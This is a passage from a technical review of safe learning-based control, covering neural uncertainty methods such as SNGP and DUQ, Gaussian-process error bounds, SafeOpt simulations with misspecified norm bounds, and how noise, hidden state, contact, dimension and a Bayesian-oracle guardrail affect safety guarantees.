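with L₁ above zero. The upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The lower limit rules out collapse.

Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), aims to achieve the second part with residual blocks, which compute x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant of a < 1, then moving the input by a distance r changes g(x) by at most ar, so the output moves by between (1 − a)r and (1 + a)r. To keep a small, SNGP limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

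The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With a = 0.5 and ten blocks, L₁ is 0.001 and L₂ is 58, so two inputs could end up a thousand times closer together in the features. At a = 1, L₁ is zero and different inputs could have identical features. The proof also requires as many features as input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the network that van Amersfoort and colleagues used in 2021 reduces them to 640. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strict preservation is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, since a small a restricts what the network can learn. They therefore recommend a looser limit that preserves distances only approximately.

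For the output layer, SNGP approximates a GP by computing a fixed set of random cosine functions of the features and fitting a Bayesian linear model to them. The variance has a closed form, and a prediction takes a single pass through the network. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrate a drawback of this approximation on a curve with a gap in its data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's interval in the gap was wide. With a million, it was as narrow as the interval where there were data, because the variance of a fixed number of weights shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. Their method, DUE, instead approximates the GP with a small set of representative inputs, and its interval in the gap stayed wide.

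DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), from the 2020 paper, uses no GP. It learns a central point in feature space for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one as the uncertainty. To prevent collapse, it penalises the network whenever the gradient of its summed class similarities has a length other than 1. This controls the output's sensitivity in only one direction, so with 14 inputs, as in the robot arm, the output could ignore changes in the other 13 directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for the penalty speculative, but found that the method failed on a toy problem without it. DUQ was also hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, failed at first but succeeded with spectral normalization and careful tuning. DUQ's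 loss function works only for classification, so DUQ cannot serve directly as a dynamics model.

### Tests under shift and against ensembles

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested SNGP, DUQ and other single-pass methods on images with gradually increasing corruption and on street scenes from a driving simulator. The methods detected unfamiliar data well, but for many of them the uncertainty was a poor guide to accuracy as conditions changed. A safe controller relies on uncertainty that tracks accuracy, because its states usually drift away from the training data gradually.

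Recent comparisons are more favourable, though they disagree about the ranking. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) concludes that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than a single network needs. It notes that because SNGP trains only one network, it misses the uncertainty about which of several quite different networks is right. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, found deep ensembles among the best methods for detecting very unfamiliar images with a network trained on ImageNet. DUQ came close to ensembles on a different task, choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label next.

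The most relevant test for dynamics models uses regression. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs from known random functions, so that they could compute the correct epistemic uncertainty at every input. They compared 17 methods by rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the inputs by uncertainty in exactly the right order. A version of SNGP scored 0.65, among the best, and deep kernel learning without spectral normalization scored 0.38. Adding spectral normalization raised the scores of four other single-network methods by about 0.1 but did not change the scores of ensembles.

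By contrast, the earlier *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that spectral normalization made little difference on CIFAR-10 images. Its networks already had residual connections, which may have preserved distances between inputs well enough for that task.

A second experiment by Wizgall and colleagues shows that distance-aware models can miss unusual combinations of inputs. They trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether uncertainty was higher for red wines. SNGP scored 97.6% and an ensemble 96.8%. They then kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that the reds differed only in their combinations of measurements. SNGP fell to 54.7%, close to chance, and the ensemble to 66.6%. A classifier trained to separate the same wines scored 95.4%, so the measurements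 were enough to tell them apart. On a robot, the equivalent would be an unusual combination of ordinary joint angles and speeds.

All these scores depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so a method whose standard deviations were all a hundred times too small would get the same scores.

### Why distance is not an error bound

None of these methods gives a uniform bound on the error of a dynamics model. Even if the features preserved every distance exactly, the variance would show how far an input is from the data but not how much the true function can change over that distance. The theorems for GPs and Lipschitz constants limit that change using the norm bound B or the constant L, and SNGP and DUQ have no equivalent. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), which builds on the SNGP design, assumes distance preservation.

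Deep kernels come closest to a neural network with a proven error bound, because the GP theorems apply to any fixed kernel, including one that contains a network. Reed and colleagues do this for dynamics models by training the network, freezing it, and applying their error bound with the resulting kernel. For a simulated car with five state variables, the average bound fell from 5.60 with a squared exponential kernel to 0.46 with the deep kernel, while the average true error fell from 0.51 to 0.06. For a simulated pendulum that starts almost upright, they used their tighter bound to certify a probability above 99.9% of staying safe for ten steps, at a stated confidence of 95%, whereas an older bound certified nothing over the same period. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) also uses deep kernels with GP error bounds, to build a finite model of a system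 for a safety filter.

These bounds need a value of B for the learned kernel. Reed and colleagues reuse the value for the ordinary kernel, arguing that a deep kernel relates the data more strongly and so should not need a larger one. This argument fails in the extreme case where the network gives two states the same features. Every function in the kernel's space then has the same value at both states, so if the true dynamics differ there, no finite B is correct. This feature collapse also makes the bound look better, because it shrinks both σ and the determinant inside β.

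The kernel must also not depend on the noise in the measurements used for prediction. This condition is met if the network is trained on one set of transitions and applied to another. Reed and colleagues seem to suggest reusing some of the training transitions when data are plentiful. Doing so would break their probabilistic proof, although their wider deterministic bound would still hold.

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* describes a simple way to rule out collapse, which is to append the raw input to the features. The features of two inputs are then at least as far apart as the inputs themselves. This suits the pendulum, which has two state variables and one torque. For the robot arm, which has 14 inputs, it brings back the problem of covering the space with data, because a new state is far from the data whenever any one of its inputs is. For camera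 images, it makes distance depend on pixel values again.

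## Simulations with a known truth: what happens when the kernel assumptions are wrong

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true function, so they can deliberately give an algorithm the wrong norm bound or kernel and count the safety violations.

Fiedler and colleagues did this in 2024 for SafeOpt, the algorithm that they modified to make LoSBO. Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015, and engineers have since used it and its variants to tune quadrotor controllers, robots and deep brain stimulation. As before, f(x) is the machine's performance with settings x, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least h. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process (GP) to the results so far, which gives a lower limit ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and an upper limit u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). It then repeats three steps:

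1. Add to the safe set every setting x′ for which some safe setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
2. Within the safe set, find the settings that could still be the best, and those where a result as good as u(x) would make new settings safe.
3. Try whichever of these has the widest interval, and update the GP.

If ℓ(x) is too high at a setting near the threshold, step 1 can admit an unsafe setting. The theory gives a β that prevents this with probability 1 − δ, but Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that used it. Programmers had set β to a constant instead, usually 2, 3 or 4.

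### How often β = 2 fails

For their first test, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one input, each with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel, and checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the GP's mean. On average, a function left this range in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets.

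The standard deviation of the failure counts across functions was 3,882. The largest possible standard deviation for counts between 0 and 10,000 that average 2,727 is about 4,450, which occurs only if every function fails either always or never. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of functions, for which the band missed the truth in most data sets. Drawing new data of the same kind rarely corrected these failures, as in the earlier example of the bump that the Bayesian interval misses every time.

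It is unclear how many of these failures occurred where there were no data. In the preprint, Fiedler and colleagues draw the measurements from [0, 1] but check the band on [−2, 2], while in the journal version they place the functions on [0, 1]. If the preprint is right, the test is harder because it includes regions without data, but a uniform bound must hold in either case.

### From a wrong bound to an accident

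A band can fail to contain the true function without causing harm, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt itself. They tested four versions, all with a correct L. One used β = 2, and the other three used the rigorous formula with δ = 0.01 and different norm bounds B. They ran each version 10,000 times on each of the 100 functions, with h set slightly below the function's average value, which made part of the input range unsafe.

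| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a safety violation | Violations for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

Final performance is 100% if the algorithm ends at the function's maximum and 0% if it ends at the safety threshold.

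The paper's text describes a single function on which SafeOpt with β = 2 broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the rigorous β, it did so in 1,338 runs when B was 2.5 and in none when B was the true norm. These counts match the worst-function column, so this function was the worst of the hundred, and SafeOpt broke the limit far less often on most of the others.

With δ = 0.01, the theorem allows violations in at most 1% of runs for each function. At B = 2.5, the average rate across functions was 0.859%, but the rate on the worst function was more than 13%. Reporting only the average could therefore make a norm bound four times too small look adequate. An engineer with one machine has one function and does not know whether its violation rate is near the average or the worst case.

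The correct bound eliminated the violations, but 30% of runs never started exploring, and doubling the bound raised this to 68%. This happens because, after one measurement at the starting point, SafeOpt can add a new setting only if the measured performance exceeds h by at least the half-width of the confidence interval. In the paper's main experiments, the noise never exceeds 0.01 and the GP assumes a noise variance of 0.01, so the rigorous half-width works out to about 1.0 for B = 10 and 2.0 for B = 20. With β = 2 it is 0.2, and LoSBO subtracts only its noise allowance of 0.02 from the measurement.

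LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance. Its L was correct, so the lack of violations confirms the proof but doesn't show how LoSBO would perform with an L that an engineer had guessed.

### The right norm with the wrong kernel

A function's norm depends on the kernel, so a norm bound that is correct for one kernel can be wrong for another. Under the squared exponential kernel exp(−(x−y)²/ℓ²), the function exp(−x²) has norm 1 when the length-scale ℓ is 1 and norm 1.9 when ℓ is 1.4. When ℓ is √2 or more, the norm is infinite, so no finite bound B is large enough.

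*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) simulates SafeOpt with the wrong kernel bandwidth but with B set to the function's true norm under the true kernel. SafeOpt violates the safety requirement. The paper's own method adjusts its intervals using feedback during the run and does not need a correct kernel.

Fiedler and colleagues tested a Matérn kernel, whose functions can be rougher than those of the squared exponential, with a length-scale four times too long. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel in one dimension, this mistake can multiply the norm by up to eight, so a bound of 10 might have to be raised to 80. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1%.

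SafeOpt and LoSBO both performed worse when the length-scale was five times too short. Using a squared exponential kernel with the right length-scale on Matérn-3/2 functions hardly changed the results. This is surprising given the theory, because those functions generally have infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel, so the theorem does not cover them. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length-scale matters more than the kernel family. That may hold for typical functions, but it does not give a bound for any particular function.

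### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

The RKHS norm can be described exactly in several ways. One description is the largest value of a formula over all finite sets of inputs, so evaluating the formula on any one set gives only a lower bound. Others are a weighted sum over the kernel's eigenfunctions and a weighted integral over frequencies, with heavier weights on high frequencies. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these descriptions and found no realistic case in which anyone had turned engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound.

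A ripple too small to see on a plot can greatly increase a function's norm. The bump 10 exp(−x²) has norm 10 under the squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1. Adding the ripple 0.001 exp(−x²) cos(2πx), which is a ten-thousandth of the bump's height, raises the norm to 16.9. If the ripple oscillates twice as fast, the norm is about 10¹⁴. The steepest slope barely changes in either case, which is why a Lipschitz constant is much easier to judge. A Matérn kernel penalises fast ripples far less, but its norm still has no everyday meaning.

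Choosing a very large B for safety does not solve the problem. In the table, even a B that is too large by a factor of two stops most runs from starting, and without a sense of scale the user cannot tell whether a given B is cautious or reckless. A tuning phase would help, but SafeOpt is meant for machines on which even one unsafe trial is unacceptable. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that safety should not rest on a norm bound. They also acknowledge that SafeOpt has worked well in many applications, and describe its behaviour in practice as "cautious" rather than strictly safe.

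### Estimating the norm from data

Data alone cannot determine B. The norm of the smoothest function that fits a set of noise-free measurements can be computed, but it is never larger than the true function's norm. Any upper bound therefore needs an additional assumption, and three recent methods make different ones.

In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) train a small neural network to predict the norm from the GP mean and the data density. They then check the prediction against thousands of random functions that fit the measurements. The theorem holds if the true norm is at most the average norm of these random functions.

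That average depends heavily on the user's choices. Each random function is a weighted sum of 100 kernel functions, with most of the weights drawn from a range such as −1 to 1. Before any data arrive, the cross terms in the squared norm average to zero, so the squared norm averages 100/3 and a typical norm is about 5.8. In the paper's example the true norm is 1, but with five measurements the method requires a bound of at least 5.71, almost the same as the typical norm implied by the user's weight range. The requirement falls to 2.96 with 20 measurements and to 1.71 with 50, so the data eventually outweigh the user's choice. With weights between −0.04 and 0.04, the starting value would be about 0.23 for any machine. Tokmak and colleagues tested that range on a function with norm 2. Their algorithm stayed safe while SafeOpt with B = 0.4 did not, but they acknowledge that the guarantee means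 little with such a narrow range.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replace the average with a high quantile and prove that the resulting algorithm is safe. They generate 1,000 random functions through the data, sort them by norm, discard the nearly 80 largest, and use the next norm as B unless the neural network predicts a higher one. With their settings, the theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, at least an 89% probability that every trial is safe, compared with 99% for SafeOpt when B is known to be correct. The method underestimated the norm for 2 of 200 random test functions, or 1%, well below the 10% that the theorem allows.

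The proof assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a prior on the true function, and that nobody can sample from the distribution the true function actually comes from. Their guarantee is therefore Bayesian, like the bound of Lederer and colleagues for functions drawn from the GP prior, and neither may hold for a particular machine that is unusual. The 200 test functions were also sums of random kernel functions, so the test was unlikely to reveal a mismatch between the generated functions and a real system.

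They answer that a fixed B is also prior knowledge, and that their estimate at least improves with data. This is a good reason to prefer the estimate to a guess where measurements are dense. But a safe learner has few measurements outside its safe set, and there the estimate still depends mostly on the generator of random functions. Both papers therefore also estimate separate norms for small regions around the data, so that wild behaviour in places the learner never visits doesn't increase the norms used near the data. The assumption about random functions must then hold in each region.

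The newest method, from Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler's *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than membership in the kernel's space requires. The norm of the smoothest function that fits the measurements then approaches the true norm at a predictable rate as the measurements get denser. Instead of generating random functions, the method computes this norm on finer and finer grids, fits a curve to the results, and extrapolates.

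For sin(2πx) and one of the Matérn kernels Wenzel and colleagues tested, the true norm is 21.192. One version of their method estimated 21.190, slightly too low, and a second version, designed to give an upper limit, returned 21.288. The second version was also slightly too low once, at 4.49873 against a true norm of 4.49880, for the same function under a rougher Matérn kernel. The convergence theorem is exact, but they acknowledge that applying it to a finite grid is partly heuristic. The measurements could miss a ripple finer than the grid, so the user has to assume that the grid is fine enough.

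The method also needs noise-free measurements at any input, and used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. This is realistic when the function is itself a computer program. In the paper's example, a fast approximation is meant to replace a chemical reactor controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, and the slow controller can be queried offline without harm. A robot learning its own dynamics cannot collect such data safely, because the grid includes states it must avoid.

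### Which functions the simulations cover

In the SafeOpt simulations, β = 2 led to violations in 28.62% of runs on one function of norm 10, even though the kernel and L were correct. This result refutes the claim that β = 2 is safe for all functions of that norm. The million runs that used the true norm had no violations, but they are weaker evidence because they cover only 100 functions, and the theorem already guarantees at least 99% safety for each.

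The rates depend on how the experimenters generated the functions. Fiedler and colleagues used two methods, and one of them produces bumpier functions that seem harder for the confidence bounds to contain. A figure such as 3.95% therefore applies to functions produced by a particular method. It is not an estimate of the accident rate on real machines, whose functions were not sampled from a kernel's function space.

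The functions are also simple. In the SafeOpt comparison they have one input and one output, and Fiedler and colleagues used only kernels whose functions are continuously differentiable, so that L exists. None of these functions has a jump like the one a collision causes, and neither SafeOpt nor LoSBO would have a valid L for a function that did. SafeOpt also works on a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three inputs. The pendulum's dynamics model has three inputs (angle, speed and torque), but the model of the seven-joint arm from earlier has 14, an angle and a velocity command for each joint.

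## Do real environments meet the assumptions?

The simulations with a known true function varied the kernel and the norm bound, but their noise and measurements satisfied the theory's assumptions. On a real machine, the other assumptions behind |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) can fail too. The proof uses each assumption at a particular step, which determines what happens when the assumption fails and whether a different proof can do without it.

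### Noise

The gambling argument requires sub-Gaussian noise with a known scale R. Recent work on safe control still makes this assumption. For example, *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) applies it to every observed state transition.

Light-tailed noise is plausible for many machines. Reed and colleagues point out that engineers usually filter out outliers and that a physical system cannot move infinitely far in one time step. The size of R is a harder problem. If gusts typically move the pendulum by 0.01 per step but the worst conceivable gust moves it by 1, a user who knows only the worst case must set R = 1.

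The theory gives useful bounds when the noise has slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution, but not when the tails may be much heavier. With 100 measurements at one input, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a grid of 5,000 points, the formula of Teutsch and colleagues allows ±0.05 for normal noise at that input, before the allowance for gaps in the grid. The allowance is the same for sub-exponential noise with both scale parameters at 0.1, a class that they say suits wind power forecast errors. If the user knows only the variance, the allowance becomes ±10, which is no better than the norm bound alone in the earlier worked example.

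*Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2019) instead replaces very large outputs with zero. Teutsch and colleagues' version of this method depends only weakly on the grid, but its width scales with the size of the outputs instead of the noise. With outputs of about 10, it gives ±39 in the same example.

Heavy tails occur in practice. *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints* (2022) tests its algorithms on a real data set with heavy-tailed noise, although its theory requires sub-Gaussian noise. One algorithm broke the constraint in an average of 21 of 10,000 rounds, and another in 47. The algorithms tolerate some violations while they learn, so these counts don't show how often the confidence bound failed.

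Noise that varies with the state satisfies the theorem as long as R covers the noisiest state. A drone that usually flies in calm air must therefore use an R large enough for the worst turbulence, even in calm air. *Gaussian Processes with State-Dependent Noise for Stochastic Control* (2023) learns the noise distribution as a function of the state, which can narrow the intervals in calm air. But the learned noise level is an estimate that could be too low, and β requires an upper limit on the noise.

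The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) learns the randomness as part of the dynamics. It runs the same control many times, estimates the probability distribution of the state at each moment, and uses it to calculate the probability that the state is in the safe region. Kernel regression then extends these probabilities to similar controls, with a confidence bound. The noise can vary with the state in an unknown way, but the user still needs norm bounds, now for the safety probabilities.

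Their guarantee also covers each moment separately. If it allows a 1% chance that the state is unsafe at any given time, far more than 1% of runs may be unsafe at some point, because different runs can be unsafe at different times.

### Observability

The theorem assumes that the learner knows every input exactly, because the inputs determine the kernel matrix. In a dynamics model the inputs are states, and sensors often measure only part of the state. *Kernel-based Learning for Safe Control of Discrete-Time Unknown Systems under Incomplete Observations* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which each state variable is the rate of change of the one before it and a sensor measures only the first. It reconstructs the others from differences between successive readings, which can multiply the sensor error by (2/T)ⁿ⁻¹ for n state variables and a time step of T.

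If the pendulum's angle sensor is accurate to 0.001 radians and takes a reading every 0.01 seconds, the reconstructed speed can be wrong by 0.2 radians per second. The learner also fits the dynamics at a slightly wrong input, which adds about another 0.2. At a speed of 1 radian per second, a friction coefficient of 0.5 changes the speed by only 0.005 per step, so the possible error is 80 times the effect the learner is trying to measure. Taking a reading every 0.1 seconds would make the two about equal, but the controller would react more slowly.

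These errors are also correlated, because two successive speed estimates share an angle reading. Yang, Dai and colleagues can allow correlated errors because they assume a hard limit on the sensor error and use a deterministic bound. Their method also requires knowing the structure of the system in advance.

A hidden variable causes a different kind of error. Suppose the pendulum carries a load that no sensor detects, and changing the load shifts the next state by 0.3. While the load stays the same, more measurements narrow the interval around the dynamics for that load. In the earlier example, the interval was ±0.14 after 100 measurements at the same input. When the load changes, the true value is outside the interval, but the model's uncertainty does not increase.

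Teutsch and colleagues prove a bound that holds for correlated errors if the user supplies an upper limit on the errors' covariance. In the example with 100 measurements, perfectly correlated errors raise the noise allowance from ±0.05 to ±0.5, and further measurements do not reduce it. The bound then applies to the average dynamics, so a controller must add the effect of the hidden variable back in when it predicts the next state.

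With a delay, the next state depends on earlier actions as well as the current one. The usual remedy is to add past measurements and actions to the model's inputs, which makes the delayed system predictable again. But every added input raises the input dimension, and past measurements contain sensor noise. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) reviews such input–output models alongside models that use a state.

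A Gaussian process (GP) state-space model treats the state itself as unknown and infers it together with the dynamics. Exact inference is intractable, so researchers use approximations, and the uniform bounds for known inputs do not apply to the result. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) also infers the physical state from past observations, and it checks constraints using the resulting probability distribution. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans from camera images and assumes that its learned latent state contains everything needed to predict the next one. That assumption fails if a hidden load affects the motion but leaves no trace in the images, because no encoder can recover it.

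### How the learner collects data

The gambling argument allows each input to depend on earlier measurements, but not on the noise in the current measurement. That allowance matters for dynamics because in a continuous run each new state is the output of one step and the input to the next, so the inputs always contain earlier noise.

Some of the tighter bounds don't allow this. Teutsch and colleagues assume the inputs are fixed in advance, as do Fiedler and colleagues in their alternative 2021 bound. *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) requires inputs independent of the noise.

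A simple example shows why the restriction matters. Suppose a learner measures a setting once and, if the result is below the true value, measures again and averages the two. With normal noise of standard deviation R, the estimate is too high by 0.2R on average, although every measurement is unbiased. The gambling argument still holds for such a learner, as do deterministic bounds such as that of Lahr and colleagues, but a proof that assumes fixed inputs does not.

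Adaptive data collection widens confidence bounds. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) note in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* that the width of the bounds for sequentially chosen inputs depends on the information gain, and that in general no proof can remove this dependence.

To find a good policy, the learner needs a valid bound and must also be able to reach informative states. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume it can, and the three expected-cost methods reset the system after each episode. Brogat-Motte and colleagues instead learn the probability that a control will end in a region from which a reset is possible, starting from at least one control for which this probability is known to be high. They note that a batch chemical reactor can often be reset only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur, whereas a drone can usually be reset during training. *NeoRL*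 (2024) uses no resets and bounds the performance lost while learning in a single run, but this bound does not guarantee safety.

### Contact and friction

The true function must lie in the kernel's function space, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step uses the function's norm in that space. Common kernels generate only continuous functions, so they cannot represent the bouncing ball, whose velocity at the next time step jumps between −1 and 1 metre per second. Any continuous model must be wrong by at least 1 metre per second somewhere near the jump.

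Dry friction is less extreme. It has about the same strength at any speed but reverses with the direction of motion, so the pendulum's acceleration jumps when the direction changes. Over a time step, this produces a kink in the next state instead of a jump, so a Lipschitz bound can still hold, but the assumptions of a smooth kernel do not.

Rougher kernels don't solve the problem, because no Matérn kernel's space contains the dynamics of a pendulum with dry friction. Functions in the space of a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν and d inputs have ν + d/2 square-integrable derivatives, counting fractional ones. Dry friction puts a kink along a surface in the dynamics, and a function with such a kink has fewer than 1.5. The pendulum has three inputs (angle, speed and torque), so ν + d/2 is above 1.5 for every ν.

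Functions in the space can come arbitrarily close to the kinked one, but their norms grow without limit as they do. The practical question is therefore how much a small mismatch costs. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) notes that the standard confidence bounds are no longer valid. In *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026), the true function need only be within ε of a function with norm at most B, and β increases by

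ε√(N/λ).

This term comes from the same Cauchy–Schwarz step that handles the noise, because N errors of size ε form a vector of length ε√N. With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the term adds 1 to β after 100 measurements and 10 after 10,000. For the bouncing ball, ε is at least 1, so the term adds at least 100 and 1,000 after the same numbers of measurements. The 2026 algorithm slows this growth by splitting the input space into regions and counting only the measurements inside each one. A robot could also use separate models on either side of contact, but someone must specify where contact occurs.

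### Wear and other agents

The proof assumes that all the measurements come from one fixed function. Scampicchio and colleagues mention that a robot arm's dynamics might change over time because of mechanical stress. If the user knows a limit on the rate of change, the Cauchy–Schwarz step again gives the amount to add to β. Suppose that wear changes the function by at most 10⁻⁶ between measurements, and that λ = 0.01. Then β must increase by about 6 for a model of the current function that uses the latest 10,000 measurements, and by about 5,800 for one that uses the latest million.

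Old data can make the bound worse, so the learner should eventually discard it. But then σ increases wherever the learner has not visited recently, and a previously certified region may become uncertain again. The certificates of Berkenkamp and colleagues remain valid indefinitely under fixed dynamics, but they would have to expire if the dynamics change.

Other people and vehicles are harder to model than wear because they respond to the learner. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a car that turns left across traffic. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change how other road users behave. A model f(x, u) can include these reactions if they depend only on the observed state and the current action. But if drivers learn to expect the car to give way and become bolder, the car's own policy changes the dynamics.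 Ma and colleagues also note that recorded data contain outcomes only for the actions a driver took, so claims about other actions need causal assumptions.

The method of Ganguly and colleagues allows for an opponent, but only with its weaker guarantee about average violations.

### Dimension

As data accumulate, the determinant in β grows much faster when there are many input dimensions. With the earlier values B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, and a squared exponential kernel of length-scale 1, β is about 24 after 10,000 measurements spread evenly over an interval of length 10. If the same number of measurements are spread at random over a region of that width in each of the 14 input dimensions of the seven-joint robot arm, almost every measurement is unrelated to the others, and β is about 225. The standard deviation σ is still close to 1 at most new points, so the bound there is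 far wider than the ±10 that the norm alone gives.

Janz and colleagues derive exact growth rates, up to constant factors, for the largest possible information gain. For a Matérn kernel it grows as (N/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)). They note that Vakili and others obtained nearly the same rate by making an assumption about the kernel's eigenfunctions that, to their knowledge, nobody has verified for this kernel. In a dynamics model, d is the number of state variables plus the number of action variables, as in the regret bound of *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026). With ν = 2.5, 100 times as much data can increase the information gain by a factor of 2.2 when d = 1, 5.6 when d = 3 and 30 when d = 14.

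The width of the interval is βσ. At the inputs the learner visits, the average σ² is roughly the information gain divided by N, and β grows as the square root of the information gain. The average width therefore shrinks with more data only if d is below 2ν. The pendulum with ν = 2.5 meets this condition, but the arm would need ν above 7.

Vignola and colleagues' theorem on how quickly SBSRL learns requires the cube of the information gain to grow more slowly than N. They call this condition mild, and it holds for the squared exponential kernel and for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. By the rate above, a Matérn kernel needs ν > d, so ν = 2.5 fails even for the pendulum, and the arm needs ν > 14. A kernel that smooth rules out the kinks and jumps in a robot's dynamics when it touches things. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) similarly warns that kernel methods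 can perform much worse when the dimension is high and the function is not very smooth.

For the squared exponential kernel, the information gain grows only as a power of log N. Srinivas and colleagues therefore argue in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), the preprint of their 2010 paper, that smoothness "effectively combats the curse of dimensionality". This is true in the limit, but the power of log N is about d + 1. With 14 inputs, λ = 1 and the unknown constant set to 1, even the sharper formula of Janz and colleagues falls below N only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ measurements, which would take about a million years at 100 measurements per second.

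The bound of Teutsch and colleagues reduces the effect of noise in high dimensions. For the 14 inputs and a fine grid, its noise factor is about 22, versus about 215 in the standard formula. But it requires inputs that don't depend on the noise. The other option is to stay near known trajectories, as Knuth and colleagues did with their arm.

### Is the true system in the model class?

The containment step requires the true system, or something close to it, to be in the plausible set, an assumption statisticians call realizability. For a GP, the kernel and the norm bound B must both suit the true function. Yang, Dai and colleagues argue that the assumption "imposes no practical restrictions" because it amounts to Lipschitz continuity, which they say follows from continuity. Neither step holds in general, because |x| is Lipschitz continuous but can violate the assumption, and √x is continuous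 but not Lipschitz continuous near zero.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guarantee that doesn't use kernels in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their guardrail would reject an AI system's action if the probability of harm is too high. The method assigns prior probabilities to a list of theories about the world and updates them by Bayes' rule. A theory can describe whole sequences of observations, so it can include hidden variables, wear and people who react, and the agent doesn't need to observe the full state.

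The proof is similar to the gambling argument. If the true theory has prior probability p, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not increase on average, so with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δp. Bengio and colleagues then form a set of credible theories, which includes each theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the total for all theories that are at least as probable. If α is below δp, the set contains the true theory at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is then an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

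An experiment tested this on a simulated choice between ten actions, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion. There were 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and deaths and rewards were both low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent.

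For large α, the estimated harm was still above the true harm much more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but this came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm.

The guarantee's requirement that p be above zero is also a realizability assumption. The list of theories must be countable, but the pendulum's friction can be any number in a range. If the list contains only values such as 0.20 and 0.21, it omits a true value of 0.2037. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior then settles on the listed theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how well a theory predicts the data. But a rare accident contributes very little to this measure, so the closest theory may still be wrong about harm. The open problems Bengio and colleagues list include how to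 handle theories that explain only part of the world, how to compute the posterior, and how to correct for errors in that computation.

Ma and colleagues argue that better calibration cannot reveal a hazard the model cannot represent. Suppose 1% of a floor is wet, a robot always slips there, and its model has no variable for wetness. The model is perfectly calibrated on average if it predicts a 1% chance of slipping everywhere. If the robot then starts using an entrance where the floor is always wet, the model still predicts 1%.

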